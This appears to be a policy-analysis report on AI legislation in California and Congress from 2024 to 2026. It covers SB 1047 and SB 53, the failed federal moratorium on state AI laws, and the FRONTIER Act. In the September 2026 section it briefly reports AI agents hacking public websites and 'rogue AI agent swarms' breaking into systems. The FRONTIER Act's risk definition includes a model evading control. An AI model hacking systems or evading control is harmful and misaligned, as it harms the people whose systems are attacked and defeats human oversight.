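| Concern | Bill | Main duty | Votes | Main supporters | Main opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
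| Catastrophe | SB 1047 (2024) | Test the costliest models and prevent critical harm | Senate 32–1, Assembly 41–9 (press count) | AI safety groups, SAG-AFTRA | OpenAI, Google, Meta, CalChamber | Vetoed |
| Catastrophe | SB 53 (2025) | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Passed both houses | AI safety groups, Anthropic | Much of the technology industry | Signed |
| Bias | AB 2930 (2024) | Assess decision systems for discrimination | Passed Assembly, no final Senate vote | Campaigners against biased decisions | Business groups | Died |
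| Bias | AB 1018 (2025–26) | At first testing and audits, by the end explanation and appeal | Assembly 50–16, no final Senate vote | SEIU California, TechEquity Action | Over 70 opponents, including hospitals | Died |
| Work | SB 7 (2025) | Give advance notice, and have people decide on firing and discipline | Passed both houses | California Federation of Labor Unions | CalChamber | Vetoed |
| Work | SB 947 (2026) | Have people check firing and discipline decisions | Senate 29–10 | California Federation of Labor Unions, Teamsters | CalChamber | Signed |

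### Did the camps help each other?

The legislators who introduced these bills supported one another's work. Wiener, a safety advocate, voted for AB 1018 and SB 947 in committee. According to FastDemocracy, he also made the formal request to shelve AB 1018, a bias bill, in 2025. He was probably helping Bauer-Kahan rather than opposing the bill, since she had announced the delay herself and such a request normally comes from the senator who is handling an Assembly member's bill on the Senate floor.

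In 2026, Bauer-Kahan and McNerney, the main legislators on bias and on work, collaborated on AI safety. They passed a pair of bills to support voluntary outside reviews of AI. Bauer-Kahan's creates a registry of AI auditors, and McNerney's sets up a process for approving organizations that assess the risks of large models, according to a news report reproduced by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026). The bills brought back, in voluntary form, something like the audits Wiener had dropped from SB 1047.

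The evidence from outside groups is thinner. SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 and later cosponsored part of the unions' 2026 package. SEIU California sponsored AB 1018, which shows that a union will back a broad discrimination bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counted SB 947 as a victory and credited its "labor partners" (Alajaji, 2026, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*). But endorsing a bill takes little effort, and unions used their real leverage on their own bills.

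Labor leaders had considerable leverage over Newsom. They told him that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and he signed seven (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). AB 1018 can't have been one of the nine, because Newsom acted on all of them and AB 1018 never reached him.

Splitting the issues into separate bills did not give each bill different opponents. CalChamber welcomed the vetoes of SB 1047 and SB 7 and led the opposition to SB 947, which it said had "overly broad definitions" (WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026)).

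Newsom still linked the causes in public. On the day he signed SB 947, his office presented worker protections, a rule on bias in medical software and screening of orders for genetic material as parts of one "AI safety framework" (Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026)). Californians who read only the announcement might well associate AI safety with keeping their jobs.

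### Separate bills or lighter duties?

SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed, though both dealt only with catastrophe, so keeping that issue separate can't explain why SB 53 succeeded. Separation may still have been necessary. If Wiener and Bauer-Kahan had combined their 2025 proposals in one bill, the more than 70 opponents of AB 1018 would have had a reason to fight it, and the safety rules would probably have been delayed another year with the rest. A joint bill might also have led SEIU California's lobbyists to support the safety rules, but union support was not enough to save SB 7 that autumn.

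The weight of each bill's duties explains more of these outcomes. Newsom rejected a demanding safety bill and accepted a mild one, then did the same with the workplace bills. AB 1018 is the exception, since its sponsors cut it down as far as Colorado cut its law and still lost. One possible reason is that the last big cut, which removed the developers' impact assessments, came on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session ended, whereas SB 53 and SB 947 were milder well before their final votes. Another is that AB 1018 still covered a broad range of organizations, even after the cuts greatly reduced each one's duties. SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of very large companies. SB 947 reaches nearly every employer, but only for discipline and firing, and unions wanted it badly. AB 1018 would have bound employers, landlords and lenders to protect applicants, most of whom never learn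 that software turned them down.

Six bills are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The bills differ in cost, in who pays and in how well organized the beneficiaries are, and legislators wrote the later ones in response to the earlier vetoes. Newsom's circumstances also changed. By September 2026 he was expected to run for president. He signed SB 947 the day after Trump and the AI companies announced their voluntary accord, which gave a Democrat an obvious reason to look tougher.

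A 2026 law, SB 503, suggests that AB 1018 failed for some reason other than its subject, discrimination. Newsom signed SB 503, which requires developers of software that helps doctors make clinical decisions to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce biased effects. AB 1018 had dropped its own duty to prevent bias by its final version. However, SB 503 applies to only one kind of product in one industry.

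## The 2025 defeat of a freeze on state AI laws

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its bias law and, later, California from enforcing SB 53. The freeze was a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Groups that seldom agree fought it, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Before and after that vote, supporters tried to win over some opponents with carve-outs, which are exemptions meant to satisfy particular groups.

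### A freeze attached to a budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute first proposed a freeze on state AI laws in 2024, according to Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Representative Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a version of it into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax and spending changes. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI and barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term covered any software that produces a score or recommendation to influence a human decision, which includes most of what bias laws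 regulate.

Guthrie defended the freeze as a way to "protect the integrity of this project", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214, so one changed vote could have defeated it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill but later said that she hadn't known about the freeze and would have voted no if she had.

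A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but only if its provisions directly affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money (The Texas Tribune, *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI*, 2025). According to Insurance Journal (2025), Cruz first proposed that states that regulated AI lose access to a $42 billion broadband fund, then later limited the penalty to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

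An equal split among 50 states would give each state $840 million from the first fund and $10 million from the second. A state that valued its AI laws could easily have turned down $10 million. But Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the Commerce Secretary could still use the text to take away a state's broadband money.

Supporters of the freeze worried about conflicting state rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought small businesses would suffer most, since they can't afford to track every state's rules. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wanted AI regulation but thought a pause would give Congress time to get it right. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech,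 and Business Leaders Voice Support* collects these and similar arguments from business. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls the freeze the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and others.

### What the opponents wanted to protect

Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee collected statements from opponents of the freeze in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* and several later releases. They chose the statements to help defeat the freeze, so the collections show how varied the opponents were but not how much each one influenced the outcome.

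| Opponents | What they wanted to protect |
|---|---|
| 40 state attorneys general | Hundreds of existing and pending laws, and their power to enforce them |
| 260 state legislators from both parties | Their freedom to respond to new problems |
| 17 Republican governors | State power to protect residents |
| Child-safety groups | Laws on chatbots, sexual deepfakes and harmful algorithms |
| Songwriters and other artists | Control over AI copies of their voices and likenesses |
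| Unions | State rules on AI and automation at work |
| Civil rights groups | Laws against biased decisions on jobs, housing, credit and health care |
| AI safety groups | Some means of responding to dangers while Congress has no plan |
| Conservative critics of technology companies | State power, and families' protection from "Big Tech" |

Some of these groups organized together. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* describes the legislators' letter, whose lead signers were Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat. Child-safety organizations arranged it with Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both work on AI safety. A separate letter from advocacy groups had 77 signers in May, according to Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group that helped lead it. By the end of June, a similar letter had more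 than 130, including the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. More than 50 civil rights groups also wrote separately to warn about algorithmic discrimination (Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025)).

People seldom mentioned extinction in this debate, but several opponents worried about how little anyone could predict about AI over the next ten years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the freeze "far too blunt an instrument" because AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. Greene similarly wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

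AI sentience hardly came up. The nearest thing was a religious objection that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, described in Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. He said some evangelicals believe that God gave humans a special place and that nothing should supersede them. People can hold this belief about human status whether or not they think a machine could suffer.

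The opponents could act together because they only had to agree on opposing the freeze, which would have blocked laws each group cared about. Without it, Tennessee could keep protecting singers and Colorado could keep regulating hiring software, and neither state had to accept the other's law. To write one national bill, the same groups would have had to agree on whether employers must test their software for bias. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the freeze, would probably disagree with the NAACP on that question.

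### The Blackburn and Cruz compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the freeze mainly because of children and the Nashville music industry. On Sunday, June 29, she announced a deal with Cruz that changed it in three ways:

- The freeze would last five years instead of ten.
- States could still enforce "generally applicable" laws, and the text now gave examples. These were laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.
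- Such laws could apply to AI only if they did so without "undue or disproportionate burden".

Blackburn was "pleased" that the deal would exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", the business news site PYMNTS reported. But the third change, the burden test, threatened to undo this exemption. That same evening Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out that Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a singer's voice, applies almost entirely to AI companies. An ordinary fraud law might well pass the test because it treats people and AI alike, but a law that exists because of AI probably would not. They concluded that the deal would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save, and they expected companies to sue over the question.

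Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favored the freeze, instead thought the longer list of examples made those laws safer, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The R Street Institute argued in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that general civil rights laws would also stay in force. If so, employers would still have had to obey ordinary discrimination law. That reasoning does not cover Colorado's extra duties for companies that use AI, because those duties apply specifically to AI and discrimination was not among the examples.

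The compromise did not satisfy the people it was written for. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* quotes Common Sense Media's complaint that the senators had drafted the language without its input and intended it to roll back protections for children. Songwriters of North America thought any moratorium would weaken artists' rights. Groups without an exemption also stayed opposed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that the freeze would still undermine protections against discrimination, and the longshore workers' union objected that states still couldn't protect workers from automation.

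The AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, considered the new version worse in one respect, because it would also apply the burden test to common law, the rules judges have developed on matters such as negligence.

A rough calculation shows why doubts about the exemptions mattered so much. Suppose a group values its own laws at 3, and would gain 0.5 from the suspension of everyone else's because it finds some of them unwise. The original freeze is worth −3 + 0.5 = −2.5 to this group, so it joins the opposition. With a secure exemption the freeze is worth +0.5, and the group should drop out. If p is the chance that the exemption survives in court, the expected value is

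0.5 − 3(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. Arnold and Bullock thought the exemptions were more likely to fail than to hold. And a group that likes the other laws, as the NAACP presumably likes both bias laws and child-safety laws, would lose something even if its own exemption were certain.

Accounts differ on what changed Blackburn's mind. IAPP credits the letter in which 130 organizations criticized the burden clause, and reports that Blackburn left the deal when Cruz refused to remove the clause. Woolf stresses the outrage of the populist right, especially the podcaster Steve Bannon. The two explanations are compatible, because Bannon and the activist Mike Davis also complained of a "semi-truck sized" loophole. In her own statement, printed in full in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), Blackburn objected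 that the text could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On Monday night she joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision.

### What the 99 to 1 vote reveals

The freeze may have come within one vote of surviving, despite the lopsided final count. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, and Democrats were united against the freeze. Deleting a provision takes a majority, and a tie leaves the text as it is, so opponents needed four Republicans. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels, and Blackburn would have been the fourth. This count is only an estimate, because other Republicans might have joined them in a close vote. But Cruz insisted that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed it, agreed that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might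 survive (Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

Once the freeze was certain to lose, Republicans had nothing to gain by voting for it. They were trying to finish a tax bill after four in the morning, and even Cruz voted to delete his own provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the tax bill, voted to keep it.

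The Senate vote was also narrow. The amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell contains a single instruction, "Strike section 40012". That section was the Senate's condition on funding, so the Senate never voted on the House's outright ban. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) overstates the result by treating the vote as a clear rejection of federal efforts to impose such a moratorium. According to IAPP, Guthrie still wanted a freeze, Representative Jay Obernolte of California saw it as breathing room for Congress, and Senator Todd Young of Indiana would have preferred one that lasted until the end of Trump's term. Blackburn herself was willing to override state laws once Congress had passed its own rules on children's safety and privacy.

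The vote is better evidence that Republicans would not accept suspending state protections with nothing offered in return. Cruz tried to hold his party together by associating the other side with diversity policies. He told colleagues that anyone who voted to delete the freeze favored the "DEI speech police", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Afterwards he blamed "radical left-wing groups" that wanted states to "mandate woke AI". Civil rights groups had fought the freeze, but their involvement didn't drive away the Republican governors or Blackburn. These Republicans could defend children and state power without endorsing any rule on AI discrimination, which they could not have done if the groups had been promoting a joint bill.

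### The defense bill and the December order

In July, Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the defeat might deter Congress from trying again soon. It expected any new attempt to need either another budget bill or a bipartisan deal, perhaps with action on cybersecurity and children's safety. Republican leaders tried again in November without either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add a freeze to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes (Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

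Trump had said nothing specific about the freeze before the July vote, according to Axios (2025). This time he publicly called for one federal standard and complained that some states were trying to "embed DEI ideology into AI models". Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the plan. Their national association's summary of the letter (NAAG, 2025) lists scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions, especially for children and older people, but doesn't mention discrimination. A bipartisan group had good reason to start with harms that nobody defends, but this left Trump's complaint about bias rules unanswered.

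Congressional leaders left the freeze out of the defense bill in early December. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. A president can't cancel state AI laws by executive order, so Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill to override them.

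The order treated the concerns differently. The bill it proposed would not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or the state's own use of AI. But the order criticized one state law by name, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, on the ground that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups. A leaked draft had also criticized California's law on catastrophic risk as speculative, but the signed order dropped that passage. AI safety laws were still at risk, since they received no exemption either. The child-safety exemption applied only to the future bill, so it did not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. The Justice Department's first prominent target was Colorado.

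### The March 2026 framework

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its legislative framework, which recommended overriding state laws that unduly burden AI but letting states keep enforcing general laws against fraud and harm to children. It also called for new federal protections for children and for people whose voice or likeness is copied with AI. Blackburn had bargained over these two subjects in June 2025.

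| Concern | June 2025 compromise | December 2025 order | March 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Exempt, subject to the burden test | Exempt from the proposed bill | General state laws kept, new federal rules proposed |
| Artists' voices and likenesses | Exempt, subject to the burden test | No exemption | New federal protection proposed |
| AI bias | No specific exemption | Colorado's law criticized by name | No section of its own |
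| Work | No exemption | No exemption | Training and research, not new limits on employers |
| Catastrophic risk | No exemption | No exemption | States barred from regulating AI development |

The last row could matter most for laws such as SB 53, because they regulate how companies develop and test their models. Under the framework, states could apply an ordinary discrimination law to an employer that uses biased software. They would have no similar fallback for catastrophic risk, because no older state law requires anyone to publish a plan for keeping a frontier model under control.

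### Did the carve-outs divide the coalition?

Concessions mostly did not win over organizations opposed to the freeze. The 2025 compromise won over one senator for about a day, and the child-safety and music groups it favored came out against it. Some groups would not have accepted any offer. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Trump that July, states that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". Child-safety, union, arts and disability groups were still signing together in 2026, in a letter published by Check My Ads against the Great American AI Act, a later bill to override state laws.

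Carve-outs could still work, because nobody had yet offered these groups a secure one. Blackburn's exemptions came with the burden test, and those in the December order were instructions for a bill that did not exist. A child-safety group that received strong federal rules and a firm guarantee for state ones would find it harder to decide whether to keep fighting for Colorado's bias law.

Elected Republicans were easier to separate from the coalition than the organizations were, though the carve-outs may not be why. In March 2026, House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal Trump's December order. AIP's *GUARDRAILS Act of 2026* (2026) lists 35 Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans. Republicans in Congress who objected to a freeze that Trump had not publicly embraced may have been unwilling to repeal an order he had signed, whatever it exempted. Republicans outside Congress had more freedom,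 and some Republican attorneys general opposed the November plan.

Trump's warning against regulating AI did not much deter the states. Six months later, in June 2026, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* reported that they were increasingly regulating it. Colorado weakened its AI law that spring, but its governor had wanted to since 2024.

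## Congress in 2026: one large bill or several small ones

The White House framework of March 2026 left Congress to write a bill. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had seen the 2025 freeze as a way to give Congress time to legislate, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would impose safety duties on frontier developers, override some state laws for three years, and add provisions on work, security and research. Seven weeks later, they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill with the same cosponsors. By then, senators were negotiating a third version, and others were pushing narrower bills. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

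### What the June draft joined together

Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists 45 sections after the short title.

| Part of the draft | Sections | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | 11 | Published safety plans, incident reports, outside audits, whistleblower protection, the override of state laws, tougher penalties for fraud using AI, a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech |
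| Workforce | 22 | AI education, labor market data and forecasts, disclosure when AI contributes to mass layoffs |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | Renewal of a 2015 law on sharing information about threats, grants to maintainers of open-source software |
| Research and international cooperation | 9 | Computing power for researchers, test facilities, prize competitions, work on technical standards |

The draft's safety duties resembled those in California's SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for reporting a serious incident. The draft went further by requiring each company to hire a licensed outside organization to check whether the company followed its published safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

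The override was much narrower than the 2025 freeze. It covered only laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the override would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, along with a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. States could still regulate how people use AI, so most of Colorado's rules on automated decisions and California's rule on using software to fire workers would probably have survived.

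Nearly half the sections dealt with work, but they required little of employers. Large employers already have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. If AI was a "substantial factor", they would also have to say so and estimate what share of the job losses it caused. Most of the other workforce sections were for funding education or collecting information. They called for a study of a possible assistance program for workers who lost their jobs to AI, but did not create the program.

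The draft therefore combined catastrophic risk with labor displacement, but it had no section on algorithmic discrimination or AI sentience. It also included several existing bipartisan bills, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Including them can win their sponsors' support for the draft, but it can also lead their opponents to oppose it. The long-term renewal of the 2015 cybersecurity law, for example, was already stalled, partly because some politicians objected to the federal agency that handles cybersecurity.

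### Who rejected it

The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). McGuireWoods quotes the commission as objecting that the text did not meet the "enormity" of the challenge. Three House Democrats had joined in releasing the draft, so the party was divided from the first day.

Two AI safety groups objected to the override. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a former Democratic congressman, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. ARI had already begun running advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts",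 and pointed out that state laws did far more for children and consumers.

Unions joined child-safety, arts and disability groups in a letter against the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also lists industry groups among the opponents, but calls the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026), many observers doubted that the draft would get out of committee.

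Carson and Steinhauser objected to blocking new state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for the safety rules. Neither complained that a safety bill also dealt with jobs. Supporters could answer that the country would get outside audits that California doesn't require, that state attorneys general could help enforce the rules, and that only the override of state laws would expire. Whether this was a good trade depends largely on how likely states were to pass something better in those three years and how likely Congress was to strengthen its own law if a new danger appeared.

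The unions' position is harder to explain from the draft's text alone, since the override left rules on AI at work mostly untouched. But the draft offered them little, so they had no strong reason to break with allies who stood to lose more. They may also have worried that a first override would make a wider one easier to pass.

### The frontier bill by itself

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes the bill as part of the broader framework the two had released in June. The new bill left out the workforce, cybersecurity and research programs, and its safety rules differed from the earlier ones.

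| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Three Republicans and three Democrats | The same six |
| Who must publish a safety plan | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who checks that they follow it | A licensed verifier | An independent auditor, every year |
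| Who checks that the plan is good enough | A licensed verifier | A licensed verifier, but only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who licenses the verifiers | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | An under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| State laws | Three-year override of laws on AI development | Uniform national standards, to avoid a "patchwork" |
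| Work | 22 sections | Left out |

The entry on state laws in the July column is based on the sponsors' own summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The goal of a single national rulebook therefore remained after the split.

The new thresholds changed which companies the bill would cover. Suppose a laboratory has spent $2 billion on AI in three years but earned only $100 million. The June version would have exempted it from the main duties, but the July version covers it if it has trained a large enough model. However, a licensed verifier would no longer have to judge whether the laboratory's plan was adequate. An auditor would check only that the laboratory had kept its promises, so a weak plan could pass.

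The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Under the Act, a company's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking both probability and size into account.

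Read literally, this standard could permit considerable danger. A 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 billion, so a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits would pass. People worried about extinction would object that no benefits can justify a similar chance of killing everyone, and the bill does not specify how to weigh such an outcome. A supporter could reply that any usable rule must compare risks with benefits, because no developer can prove that a model poses no risk.

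ARI fought the June draft but was less hostile to the July bill, as its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows. This shift is better evidence that the sponsors had listened to criticism than that splitting the bill helped, because they rewrote the safety rules at the same time and nothing suggests that ARI had ever objected to the workforce provisions.

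The split brought no new sponsors at first. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the same six members who had released the June draft. All six stayed after the workforce provisions were removed, so their support had not depended on those provisions. The provisions might have won votes from other members, but the House never held a vote.

### The alarm of September

By September, AI agents had hacked into public websites and other systems, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned of existential risks from their companies' products. One Anthropic researcher's resignation particularly shook lawmakers, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026).

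Support for AI legislation became more visible in both parties. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a new House caucus that planned to work on a federal framework, and says the warnings "breathed new life" into existing bills. One of these, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Obernolte and Trahan again promoted the FRONTIER Act.

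Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, which they had introduced a year earlier. The bill would set up a program in the Department of Energy to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The dangers the bill lists include loss of control and damage to civil liberties and labor markets. It includes no separate benefits for workers and doesn't offer companies an override of state laws in return.

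In their letter, Hawley and Blumenthal stressed that "rogue AI agent swarms" had already broken into computer systems, and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. A recent cyberattack is easier to defend as a reason for legislation than a forecast of extinction. In the focus groups that summer, a real incident had likewise been more convincing than warnings from executives.

Despite the alarm, House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. President Trump wrote on September 14 that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", comparing it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. The comparison gave Republican voters a partisan reason to doubt warnings about AI, though Trump signed his voluntary accord with the AI companies only two weeks later.

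Hawley continued his push at a hearing on September 30, where he promoted a planned bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

### Where the Senate talks got stuck

The most promising negotiations involved the Republican majority leader, John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold's sources considered their bill the only one with a realistic chance before 2027. The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026) sets out the terms under discussion:

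- Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care", meaning that they must design their products to prevent catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- The bill would override state AI laws.

The power to block a release goes further than the Great American AI Act's main safety duties, which relied on plans and audits. But the basic trade was similar, with federal safety rules offered in exchange for limits on the states. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models, while the House bills relied more on private verifiers licensed by the government.

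Democrats also disagreed about how ambitious the bill should be. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raised concerns publicly on September 9. In October she released her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Disagreements with Anthropic had also put a nearly finished Senate bill on hold at one point, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

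The Senate's work began before the September alarm, although LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays an account in which the Anthropic resignation largely motivated that work. Cruz had scheduled a markup, a committee session for amending and voting on bills, before the August recess, but cancelled it to concentrate on child safety. In this small example, AI concerns did compete for legislators' time, but a present harm displaced catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

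By September 29 the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on a bill, so any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

### Smaller bills did not pass either

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried a much narrower approach. He planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring an AI kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably afterwards too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

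By unanimous consent, the Senate can pass a bill quickly, without debate or a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it. A narrow AI bill with 90 supporters could still fail this way. A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, by this route. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency.

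| Proposal | Scope | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Frontier models, state laws, work, cybersecurity and research | A discussion draft; its sponsors introduced the frontier part separately |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier models | In House committees since July 23 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | Catastrophic risks and state laws | No agreement when talks stalled in late September, and no law since |
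| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (S. 2938) | Federal evaluation of advanced AI | Introduced, but without the floor vote they requested |
| Warner's AI safety bill | AI safety | Blocked by a Republican objection |

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence had not become law either. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (December 2026) describes AI bills still in committee and members preparing for the next Congress. It cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, so public opinion was not the obvious obstacle.

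Congress could still pass a large bipartisan bill when its leaders wanted one. On the night of December 1, it sent Trump a bill to speed up construction permits, according to the White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026). A lack of time therefore can't fully explain why AI legislation failed.

### Did joining or splitting the issues matter?

The two House versions come close to a natural comparison, but the sponsors changed the safety rules as well as the number of subjects, and neither version got a vote. They still help to distinguish two pairings in the June draft, safety with work and safety with the override. An invented example shows why the second pairing mattered more. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican score the parts like this:

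| | Safety rules | Override of state laws | Work provisions | All three | Safety and override | Safety alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Republican | −2 | +3 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −2 |

The Democrat opposes the full package, and removing the work provisions makes it worse for her. Removing the override wins her vote but loses the Republican's. If the work provisions were worth +3 to her, perhaps because they included real assistance for displaced workers, the full package would be worth +1 to her. Both could then vote for it, as long as the extra spending lowered its value to the Republican by less than 1 point.

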